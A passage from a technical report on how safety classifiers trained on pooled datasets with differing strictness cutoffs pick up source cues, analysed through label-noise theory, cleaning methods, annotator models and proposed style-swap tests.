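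Fomin tested whether a safety classifier relies on this information by leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

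Leaving out a dataset removes its source cues, but it may also remove attacks unlike any in the remaining data, so the drop in AUC alone doesn't show which loss caused it. Fomin therefore looked at how much weight the classifier gave to individual features. Among the 50 most influential features in one model, 14 lost at least half their weight or reversed direction when a particular dataset was left out; in another model, 22 of 50 did. Yet removing the 14 features barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the drop.

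Fomin also erased the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Erasing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete the source information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source failed to close the gap.

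These results show that a prompt's dataset can be recognised and suggest that the safety classifier uses this information, but they don't show that it learned a different cutoff for each one. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. The prompts also had no severity grades, so it's impossible to look for changes confined to borderline prompts.

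Hate-speech research has the same difficulty. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed experiments in which models lost up to about 30 points of F1 when tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, attribute much of the strong performance reported within single datasets to features of the data collection, such as words that happen to occur with particular labels. A model that depends on such words will do badly on another dataset even if both were labelled using the same severity threshold.

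Girón and colleagues tested a design that keeps most source cues out of the final decision. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group. A small decision tree then assigns a label using only those answers, without receiving the post's wording or format. The tree generally did worse than a fine-tuned model on the training dataset, but its performance dropped less on other datasets. This is consistent with fine-tuned models gaining accuracy from dataset-specific cues, although the tree's lower accuracy could also reflect legitimate detail that the ten answers leave out.

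A classifier may fit one source well without having learned that source's written standard. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, trained models on six hate-speech datasets and compared the models' behaviour with each dataset's own definition. They expected at least 80% accuracy on short, clear test sentences wherever the definition covered the case, but the models often fell short. For example, one dataset's definition explicitly includes hatred against dominant groups such as men and white people, but models trained on that dataset missed much of this hatred.

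The test sentences differ in style from the training posts, which may explain some of the failures. Annotators may also not have always followed the definition, in which case a model could reproduce their labels accurately and still fail the test.

### Learning what an arbitrary marker means

Experiments with artificial tags give some evidence that a language model can learn how to treat a source and apply this to new content. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases.

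The training data contained definitions and question-and-answer pairs as separate documents. Each definition linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and began with one of two tags. The tags were random six-character strings, and nothing in the data explained them. Definitions with one tag were reliable and agreed with the question-and-answer pairs. For example, if a reliable definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the other tag were unreliable and contradicted the pairs.

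In a second round, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions about them. When they then asked about these aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definitions had carried the reliable tag. The first round of ordinary training had therefore changed how much the model learned from later statements, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

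The experiment was repeated 20 times with new tags, aliases and divisions of the data, which rules out one string happening to sound more trustworthy as the explanation. The differences were small but statistically significant. They became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size and the reliability of the tag. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and only the match between a definition and the answers mattered. When the tags were 95% reliable, the tag had more influence than the match.

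One result is inconsistent with the others. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data in a single round.

The model in the experiment learned whether to believe a source's factual claims, whereas a safety classifier would have to learn where each source sets its severity cutoff. In pooled safety data, each source's labels are a good guide to its other labels, so no source is unreliable in the experiment's sense. The experiment's source tags were also fixed strings at the start of a sentence, which are much easier to pick out than a dataset's general style. The result makes it plausible, but does not show, that a classifier could learn which standard goes with a source cue and apply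 it to new topics.

### Inferring a hidden rule and describing it

Later experiments tested whether models can infer a rule that no training example states, though none used safety labels. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports the experiment most similar to training on a set of unmarked sources. For each test, the researchers chose two simple functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on 6,000 short documents. Each document showed three input-output pairs from one of the two functions, without naming the function.

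GPT-3.5 learned to reproduce the mixture of the two functions' outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the functions from a list. A classifier could likewise reproduce the labels of a strict and a lenient source without being able to identify the two standards in its training data. The analogy is limited because the first output in each document usually revealed which function applied to the rest, whereas a safety classifier typically receives one item and has to infer the source from the item's style.

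In another task from the same work, models were trained on the results of individual coin flips and had to infer the coin's bias. Models trained on a coin that came up heads 80% of the time assigned more probability to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4 had been trained on. A pooled classifier also has to learn a proportion from individual labels.

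A model can learn to apply a rule without being able to state it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard". It reached more than 90% accuracy on ten rules, including on inputs altered to reveal whether it had learned a different rule. When asked to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. After training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly.

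Newer models do better. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it classified best, although it learned from examples in its prompt rather than through fine-tuning.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied numerical standards, which are more like severity cutoffs. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights for five features of a purchase. "Macbeth", for example, might care a great deal about a flat's ceiling height and dislike natural light. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The weights implied by the models' later choices correlated with the true ones at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights the models reported correlated with those they actually used at only 0.54 and 0.50. After the models practised reporting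 weights for half the characters, these correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half.

A single model can thus hold many numerical standards and apply the right one when a name indicates which to use. However, each character chose only one kind of item, flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The model never had to apply two standards to the same kind of item, but a safety classifier must do this when one source is strict and another is lenient.

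A model may also be able to describe its own behaviour only on the subject it was trained on. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, though no training example said so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a very small change to a model's parameters produced such self-descriptions, but that the ability did not appear in every case and each task had its own internal representation. Even if a guard model could accurately describe its standard for violence, its description of its standard for fraud would still need checking.

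Most of the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may describe their rules more accurately. An accurate description would help with auditing a deployed classifier but wouldn't make its decisions more consistent. The inconsistency comes from applying different cutoffs to different styles, which a classifier can do without being able to describe its rules.

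### Tests that would detect the behaviour

The most direct test is to rewrite borderline questions from the strict source in the lenient source's style, keeping their severity the same, and compare the classifier's scores before and after. With two sources, the formula predicts that a borderline item's score changes by the same amount as its probability of coming from the strict source. A rewrite that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6 should lower the score by 0.3. If the classifier ignores source cues, the score should stay the same.

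Benign and extreme items serve as controls. Their scores should not change if the classifier has learned each source's cutoff, but they probably will if it has only learned that one style is usually unsafe. Paraphrases that keep the original style would show how much scores vary with wording alone. People who don't know why the items were rewritten should also grade both versions, since making a blunt question polite may change its apparent intent.

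Rewriting a passage may leave many cues to its source. Mansour and Heckel had a language model paraphrase passages from two web collections and trained a new classifier to tell the paraphrases apart, a task where chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy fell from 87.4% on the originals to 83.2% on the most faithful paraphrases, and to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged lists and paragraph breaks. A style-swap test therefore needs a separate source classifier to measure how far each rewrite has moved from its original source's style. Otherwise, a researcher might conclude that the safety classifier ignores style when the rewrites had changed the style too little.

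Suh and Chang's work suggests a way to produce stronger swaps. They trained a separate model on each conversation dataset to write a user's messages from a short statement of what the user wants. When two of these models received the same statements and talked to the same chatbot, a classifier could usually identify which dataset each was trained on. A researcher could use similar models to write one borderline request in the styles of two datasets, and check that both versions are equally severe.

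Another test is to predict the source from the classifier's internal activations, as Fomin did. Because an ordinary language model's activations already contain this information, the researcher should compare activations before and after safety training, and look at borderline items separately. Success would show only that the source is recognisable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make the same point about their attempt to read the tags from a model's activations. With the standard word order in the definitions, a simple classifier could not tell from the activations which tag had introduced an alias, although the model had learned to treat the two tags differently. So failure to predict the source is some evidence that the safety classifier doesn't use it, but is not conclusive.

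Neither test can fully separate the effect of a learned cutoff from that of a style that sounds more harmful. To do that, the researcher has to control which style goes with which standard. Suppose they write every item in two styles, A and B, and train three classifiers. The first gets strict labels for style A and lenient labels for style B, the second gets the reverse, and the third gets labels from a standard chosen at random for each item. The burglary question's score would then depend on what the classifier has learned.

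| What the classifier has learned | Run 1: A strict, B lenient | Run 2: A lenient, B strict | Run 3: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cutoff for each style | A near 1, B near 0 | A near 0, B near 1 | both near 0.5 |
| To ignore style | both near 0.5 | both near 0.5 | both near 0.5 |
| To ignore the sources, but A sounds more harmful | A above B | A above B | A above B |

The random run serves the same purpose as the 50% reliable tags in the experiment on aliases. It also shows whether the classifier has memorised individual labels. If it has, its scores on new borderline items would scatter towards 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

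To test whether a standard carries over to other categories of harm, the researcher could leave one category, such as drugs, out of the style A training data and include it only in style B. They would train the classifier once with strict labels for style A and once with lenient ones, then give it borderline drug questions in style A. If it flags them after the strict run and passes them after the lenient run, it has learned a general level of strictness for style A. If its answers follow the style B labels in both runs, it has learned a separate cutoff for each kind of content.

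## Strictness differences as label noise

A developer who needs one particular standard can treat every label that departs from it as an error, regardless of what each source meant. Researchers have studied label noise since the 1980s, so the developer can then use many existing methods and theorems. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), methods that treat disagreement as noise assume that every item has a single objective label. The developer doesn't have to believe this to use them and can simply define the target standard's labels as correct.

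If the middle source's standard is the target in the 40/35/25 mixture, the strict source flips 40% of the labels on low-severity items to "unsafe", and the lenient source flips 25% of the labels on moderate items to "safe". All other labels match the target.

### Three kinds of noise

Theoretical guarantees depend on which items have wrong labels. Let ρ_safe(x) be the probability that an item x is labelled "unsafe" when its correct label is "safe", and let ρ_unsafe(x) be the probability that it is labelled "safe" when its correct label is "unsafe".

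Noise is class-conditional if both rates are constant. Every safe item then has the same chance of a wrong label, whether it is a cake recipe or a question about burglars and dogs. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) attributes this kind of noise to systematic confusion between classes. Noise is instance-dependent if the rates vary from item to item, as in medical diagnosis, where some images are much harder to read than others. Boundary-consistent noise is instance-dependent noise whose rates rise as items approach the line between safe and unsafe. Most results also require the two rates to sum to less than 1 for every item, so that each label still carries some information about the correct one.

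Mixed strictness produces instance-dependent noise. Benign and low items are both safe under the target standard, but low items are mislabelled 40% of the time and benign items never are. The noise is also boundary-consistent, because all the wrong labels are in the two tiers on either side of the target line.

### Corrections that assume constant rates

If noise is class-conditional and the developer knows its rates, an exact correction exists. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss for an observed label y with

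corrected loss(y) = [(1 − ρ_y′) · loss(y) − ρ_y · loss(y′)] / (1 − ρ_safe − ρ_unsafe),

where y′ is the other label. Averaged over the noise, this equals the loss that the correct label would have given. An alternative is to keep the ordinary loss and move the cutoff on the noisy probability from 0.5 to (1 − ρ_unsafe + ρ_safe)/2. On one synthetic dataset, their methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

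*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the corrected loss to neural networks with many classes and added a "forward" version, which did better in its experiments. The forward version changes the prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives an item probability p of being unsafe, the method calculates how often such an item would be labelled "unsafe" after the noise, (1 − ρ_unsafe)p + ρ_safe(1 − p), and compares this with the observed label.

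To apply this to mixed strictness, suppose the tiers occur in the same proportions as in FlexBench, where half the items are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The average flip rate is then 8% for safe items and 8.3% for unsafe ones. Using these averages in the forward correction gives the following scores.

| Severity | Correct probability | Pooled score | Score after correction |
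|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction barely changes the borderline scores because it assumes the noise is spread evenly over all the data, when all of it falls in the quarter that is low or moderate. Moving the cutoff does no better. In this mixture the corrected cutoff is 0.498, which changes nothing. If the strict share rises to 55% (with 25% and 20% for the others), the corrected cutoff is 0.52, but low items now score 0.55 and are still flagged.

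The corrected loss can also do harm. Patrini and colleagues note that it can be negative. With cross-entropy and these average rates, the loss on a cake recipe falls without limit as the score approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making the classifier more confident about items that nobody disputes.

The developer also has to estimate the rates. Patrini and colleagues do this with "perfect examples", items that certainly belong to one class, by measuring how often they carry the other label. In pooled safety data, the obvious candidates are harmless recipes and extreme threats. The sources agree on how to label these, so the estimated rates are zero and the method makes no correction.

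The forward correction would work if the developer entered the borderline band's own rates, 40% and 25%. The best score would then be 0 for low items and 1 for moderate ones, and benign and high items would stay at 0 and 1 because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. But to measure those rates, the developer needs borderline items labelled under the target standard, and once it has those, it is simpler to choose a decision cutoff between 0.40 and 0.75.

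### What survives when flip rates vary

Menon and colleagues start from a formula that covers all three kinds of noise. If η(x) is the probability that the correct label is "unsafe", the probability of observing the label "unsafe" is

η̄(x) = (1 − ρ_unsafe(x)) · η(x) + ρ_safe(x) · (1 − η(x)).

Under the moderate standard, η is 0 for a low item and 1 for a moderate one. The formula gives these items scores of 0.40 and 0.75, the same as adding up the sources' shares.

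Their result about the 0.5 cutoff concerns noise with a single flip rate f(x), which depends on the item but not on its correct label. The example fits, because each item has only one correct label and the other rate never comes into play. The formula then simplifies to

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

Label noise moves every probability towards 0.5, but none crosses 0.5 as long as f(x), the chance that a label is flipped, is below one half. The probability for low items rises from 0 to 0.40 and the probability for moderate items falls from 1 to 0.75, so a cutoff of 0.5 still separates them.

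That describes a perfect learner, but Menon and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect one. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. Its excess error on the correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where f_max is the highest flip rate of any item. In the example, f_max is 0.40 and the multiplier is 5, so a classifier with an excess error of one percentage point on the pooled labels may have an excess error of up to five points on the moderate standard. The multiplier is 10 when the strict share is 45%, and 50 when it is 49%. The guarantee therefore becomes weak well before the strict source reaches a majority.

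An experiment with handwritten sixes and sevens shows a similar decline. The researchers flipped training labels more often for digits close to the boundary. Their algorithm agreed with the correct labels on 98.6% of test digits with 16% of the training labels flipped, and on 81% with 45% flipped.

Developers often want a cutoff other than 0.5 because misses and false alarms are not equally bad. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff on a correct probability is 0.25. The shift of f(x)(1 − 2t) described earlier makes the right cutoff on the pooled score differ from tier to tier.

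| Severity | Flip rate | Pooled score | Cutoff needed for t = 0.25 | For t = 0.5 | For t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| High or extreme | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With these adjusted cutoffs, every column gives the moderate standard. If the developer applies an unadjusted cutoff of 0.25 throughout, the system also flags low items, and an unadjusted cutoff of 0.9 lets moderate items pass. The developer meant to change the balance between misses and false alarms but has switched to the strict or lenient standard.

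Menon and colleagues also prove that boundary-consistent noise preserves the ranking of items, so the ranking with the best AUC on the noisy labels also has the best AUC on the correct ones. The proof requires three conditions besides the limit on total noise, and the example meets all of them.

- Some score must put items in the same order as their correct probabilities. Severity does this.
- Flip rates must not fall as the score rises towards the line, and must not rise beyond it. Here they are 0 and 0.40 below the line, then 0.25, 0 and 0 above it.
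- The flip rate for unsafe items minus the rate for safe items must never increase as the score rises. With a single flip rate for both, the difference is always zero.

The ranking can fail without the last condition. Suppose annotators wrongly flag 40% of the safe items below the line and make no other mistakes. An item with a 49% chance of being unsafe then receives the label "unsafe" 69% of the time, while an item with a 51% chance receives it only 51% of the time.

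### Where the guarantees fail

Which labels count as errors depends on the standard the developer chooses as the target. The flip rates for the 40/35/25 mixture are as follows.

| Severity | Strict target | Moderate target | Lenient target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Moderate | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| High or extreme | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the moderate target keeps every rate below one half. In general, a target agrees with most of the labels in every tier only if it is the weighted median of the sources' cutoffs, so a developer who wants any other standard can't rely on the 0.5 result. The moderate target also fails once the strict share passes one half.

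The ranking is more robust. At a strict share of 55%, low items score 0.55 and moderate items 0.80, still in the right order, and a cutoff of 0.7 would recover the moderate standard. If both labels share a flip rate above one half, total noise exceeds the theorem's limit, but here the order follows directly from the mixture formula, because any source that rejects an item also rejects more severe ones.

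Source cues can also destroy the ranking, because the flip rate then depends on style as well as severity. In the earlier three-source example of forum and chatbot styles, with the middle standard as the target, the flip rate for low items is 80% in forum style and 10% in chatbot style. For moderate items, the rates are reversed. If both styles are equally common, the average flip rate is 45% in each tier. A developer who checks only averages would conclude that a cutoff of 0.5 is safe, but no single cutoff gives the middle standard in both styles.

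A close parallel exists in medicine, where hospital datasets often count untested patients as healthy and doctors may test one group more readily than another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, simulated two groups of patients with a separate testing threshold for each. A threshold corresponds to a labelling cutoff and a group to a style, although here the only possible labelling errors are missed cases. As the threshold for the high-risk group rose, models trained on the resulting records ranked patients increasingly unevenly across the two groups. When the threshold rose for the low-risk group instead, the difference in AUC between the groups stayed at 0.01 or less, because that group had fewer cases to miss. By analogy, a lenient source should do the most damage when most harmful content appears in its style.

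Chang and colleagues also found larger gaps when the doctors' decisions to test and the disease itself depended on different combinations of risk factors. The equivalent in safety data is a source that defines harm differently, so no cutoff on the shared severity scale reproduces its labels.

No algorithm can solve this problem from the pooled labels alone. A developer who wants the strict standard and one who wants the lenient standard could have the same dataset, and nothing in it indicates which labels are correct. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove a general result of this kind. If flip rates can vary with both the item and its correct label, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate without correctly labelled examples or strong assumptions about the data.

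### Why F-score and balanced error are not protected

Researchers usually compare guard models by F1 rather than accuracy, and some evaluations use balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Menon and colleagues show that their guarantee doesn't extend to these measures, because the best classifier for F1 or balanced error generally uses a cutoff other than 0.5. For balanced error, the best cutoff is the overall share of unsafe labels. For F1, it is half the highest F1 that any classifier could reach.

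The difference can change which standard a developer ends up with. If the tiers are as common as they are in FlexBench, 39.4% of the pooled labels in the 40/35/25 mixture are "unsafe". Low items score 0.40, just above that figure, so minimising balanced error on the pooled labels leads to the strict standard. The strict standard has a balanced error of 8.8%, against 8.9% for the moderate standard, but the moderate standard has the lower ordinary error rate, at 8.1% against 10.6%.

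F1 still favours the moderate standard in this mixture. If the strict share rises to 45% and the moderate share falls to 30%, F1 on the pooled labels is 0.889 for the strict standard and 0.887 for the moderate one. Tuning for F1 would then select the strict standard, while a cutoff of 0.5 would still give the moderate one. The difference is tiny, but an automatic search for the best cutoff would still choose the strict standard, with no indication that the standard had changed.

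Class-conditional noise is less of a problem here. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that this noise doesn't change which classifiers have the best balanced error and the best AUC, provided training uses a symmetric loss. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, which is not true of cross-entropy. A drawback for safety work is that the output of a model trained with a symmetric loss can't be used to recover the probability that an item is unsafe. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) develops methods for a wider family of measures, but also only for class-conditional noise.

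### What filtering removes

A developer can try to find and delete wrong labels instead of correcting for them. One way is small-loss selection, which *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes as widely adopted. This method keeps the examples on which the model has a low loss, on the assumption that a label with a high loss is probably wrong.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for deleting examples with a loss above log 2, about 0.69. In the setting it analyses, there is a point early in training when all correctly labelled examples have a loss of at most log 2 and all wrongly labelled ones have a loss of at least log 2. A loss of log 2 means the model gives the observed label a probability of exactly 0.5, so the rule deletes every label with a probability below 0.5.

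Suppose a pooled classifier has learned the scores in the 40/35/25 mixture, and the developer applies this rule.

| Label in the data | Sources that gave it | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low item, "safe" | middle and lenient | 0.51 | kept |
| Low item, "unsafe" | strict | 0.92 | deleted |
| Moderate item, "unsafe" | strict and middle | 0.29 | kept |
| Moderate item, "safe" | lenient | 1.39 | deleted |

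The filter deletes every label the strict source gave to a low item and every label the lenient source gave to a moderate one, though none of these labels was careless. A classifier retrained on the remaining data would learn the moderate standard with scores of 0 and 1, which is ideal if that is the target. If the developer wanted the strict standard, the filter has removed the only labels that distinguished it. The retrained classifier would also lack the intermediate scores that would have let an operator change standards later by moving the decision cutoff.

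Other cleaning methods also shift the labels on low items towards "safe". Some judge a label by whether it matches the labels on similar items. Because 60% of the labels on low items are "safe", the strict source's labels again look wrong. Label refurbishment, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists among the main approaches, replaces each label with a blend of the label and the model's prediction. If the method rounds the prediction to safe or unsafe and then weights the two equally, the average label on low items falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

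Filters also make mistakes when noise varies between items. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested loss-based selection on small photographs with 40% instance-dependent noise. At one setting, the filter found only 23% of the correctly labelled images after 10 passes through the data and 11% after 60. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), two selection methods applied to skin images with 20% label noise discarded every correctly labelled example of some rare classes early in training. Safety data also has rare classes, such as suicide and self-harm in Llama Guard's dataset, and a filter could remove much of what a classifier needs to learn about them.

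### The case against calling it noise

Critics of the noise view object that a minority label may express a legitimate standard, so deleting or outvoting it throws away information. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert read posts from a sexism dataset and an emotion dataset and judged whether each minority label was a valid reading or noise. The expert judged most of them valid, though some were plainly mistakes, such as the label "none" on a remark that ugly women don't count. GPT-3.5's classifications matched the expert's 87% of the time.

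*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* makes the argument specifically for differences in cutoffs. Annotators disagreed on 950 test posts in HateXplain, and on 405 of those they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The overlap in the words they highlighted, described earlier, is good evidence that misreading was not the main cause, but each post had only three annotators, so any single two-to-one split could still be a mistake.

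In the same experiments, training on majority labels made a model more confident in its mistakes. When it misclassified a post on the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. However, the second model was less accurate on disputed posts, at 54.5% against 57.9%. Its final answer averaged the annotators' outputs, which may have hidden the minority judgements it had learned.

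In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) also found that preserving disagreement involved a trade-off. They collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled for sexism by three native speakers of its dialect. Models fine-tuned on the split of votes matched the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones. The models also couldn't reliably identify which comments were contested.

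These results don't rule out treating strictness as noise. The minority labels contribute little that the developer needs if the target is the weighted median standard, the flip rates stay well below one half in every style, and the system only needs a yes-or-no answer at 0.5. Otherwise, the objection matters in practice, because a noise method may suppress the only examples of the standard the developer wants.

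A developer who kept the column recording each label's source could still remove genuine mistakes by filtering each source separately. In the strict source, an "unsafe" label on the burglars-and-dogs question is consistent with the other labels, while a careless "safe" label on a request for a break-in plan stands out.

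## Estimating how strict each source is

A developer needs to know each source's labelling cutoff to tell which labels conflict with a target standard. Datasets rarely come with cutoffs on a common scale, so the developer has to estimate them from the labels. The share of items that a source flags is a poor guide to its cutoff. A source that flags 30% of its items could have a strict cutoff and mostly mild content, or a lenient cutoff and mostly harmful content.

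| | Benign | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme | Cutoff | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 70% | 15% | 10% | 4% | 1% | low | 30% |
| Dataset 2 | 40% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 10% | high | 30% |

The developer sees only the last column and the texts. Under dataset 1's cutoff, 60% of the items in dataset 2 would have been flagged.

More labels of the same kind don't help, because strictness is not identifiable from two datasets with no items in common. This means that different cutoffs fit the labels equally well. For example, if we add one tier to the severity of every item in dataset 1 and one tier to that dataset's cutoff, every comparison of s(x) with θ comes out as before, so the labels stay the same.

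One option is to assume that both sources drew their items at random from the same pool, in which case a higher flag rate means a lower cutoff. This is reasonable for annotators who receive random batches of one dataset, but usually wrong for datasets from different teams, because teams choose what to collect. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues put hate speech at 1% or less of online comments and oversampled hateful ones for their dataset. Its flag rate therefore reflects that choice as well as the annotators' standards.

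A developer can also estimate strictness using anchor items, which several sources have labelled. An anchor item has the same severity whoever labels it, so anchors fix the position of one source's scale relative to another's. They are easy to get if a source is a labelling model, because the developer can run it on the other sources' items. For a human-labelled dataset, someone has to find the original annotators or train new ones on the original guidelines, and new annotators may apply the guidelines differently.

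### An example with 100 anchor items

Suppose sources A and B both label 100 anchor items. A flags 60 and B flags 35. The totals fit two very different situations.

| | B's flags all lie within A's | Ten of B's flags lie outside A's |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 35 | 25 |
| Only A flags | 25 | 35 |
| Only B flags | 0 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 40 | 30 |

In the first situation, a difference in cutoff can explain the whole pattern: A is stricter, and 25 of the anchors lie between the two cutoffs. A difference in coverage could produce the same pattern, so the developer should still read the 25 items to see whether they are mild or just all about one subject.

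In the second case, different cutoffs on one scale cannot explain the ten items that only B flags. If two sources flagged 60 and 35 items independently, they would overlap on 21 on average, so an overlap of 25 is barely above chance. Mistakes could explain these counts, but if both sources reversed their own judgements at random at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 17%. The recheck of expert moderators' labels described earlier found apparent errors in at most 8% of either group.

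Asking each source to label the ten items again would help, since random mistakes mostly won't recur and a different definition of harm will.

A hundred anchors give only a rough estimate. The gap of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points in the first situation and 12 in the second. Even if there are no anchors that only B flags, the true rate of such items could be as high as 3%.

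The shared anchor items must also include borderline cases, because two sources with very different cutoffs will still agree on cake recipes and explicit threats. Without severity grades for the anchors, the comparison shows only how many of them fall between the two cutoffs, and those items could span two whole severity tiers or sit close together within one.

### An error rate for each source and class

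Statistical models extend this comparison to many sources that each label some of the items. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known one in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe it as a model with a hidden true label y for each item and a table of error rates for each annotator. With the labels safe and unsafe, the probability of seeing a particular set of votes on an item is

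P(votes) = Σ_y P(y) · Π_k P(vote_k | y).

The product assumes that the sources' votes are independent once the true label is known. For example, if one annotator wrongly flags a safe item, another annotator must be no more likely to flag that item than any other safe item.

Nobody observes the true label y, so the usual algorithm alternates between two steps. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each source flags safe items and how often it flags unsafe ones. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability that each item is unsafe, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

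The Dawid–Skene model can appear to fit well even when sources differ in strictness. Suppose the strict, middle and lenient sources all label the same items without mistakes, and the items follow FlexBench's proportions (half benign and an eighth in each other tier). The model then reproduces the frequency of every voting pattern exactly, with these rates.

| Source | Flags items the model treats as unsafe | Flags items the model treats as safe |
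|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100% | 20% |
| Middle | 100% | 0% |
| Lenient | 67% | 0% |

The fitted "true label" is the label from the source of middle strictness. The other two sources appear to make errors, but the direction of the errors shows how strict they are, since the stricter source only raises false alarms and the more lenient one only misses unsafe examples.

The size of the errors is less informative because it depends on the mix of content. If low-severity items made up 5% of the data instead of 12.5%, with benign items making up the difference, the strict source's false-alarm rate would fall from 20% to 8% even though its cutoff had not changed.

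Some models give each annotator a single quality score instead of a rate for each class, so they can't distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones. In the example, the strict and lenient sources each disagree with the middle one on 12.5% of items, so both would be 87.5% accurate. GLAD, a model of this type, also estimates how difficult each item is. *GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dawid–Skene has generally been more reliable than GLAD in comparisons on crowdsourced data.

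Dawid and Skene published their algorithm without proving that the labels determine the error rates. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), later work on tensors (tables with more than two dimensions) showed when they do. Those proofs don't automatically carry over to richer models. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it is unclear whether the data determine a model's parameters once it also includes item difficulty and annotator ability.

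Raykar and colleagues added a classifier to the model. It predicts the true label from the item itself, and training estimates it together with two rates for each labeller:

- sensitivity, α_k = P(source k flags | unsafe)
- specificity, β_k = P(source k passes | safe).

The classifier estimates P(unsafe | x) for each text, which replaces a fixed overall share of unsafe items. It can therefore link sources that share no items, provided they label similar texts. This link is an assumption, and it can fail when features of the text reveal its source. If every forum post comes from the strict source and every chatbot prompt from the lenient one, the model can't separate differences in how unsafe the texts are from differences in how strict the annotators are. The model also still assumes class-conditional noise, which mixed strictness doesn't produce.

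### Data programming and votes that count twice

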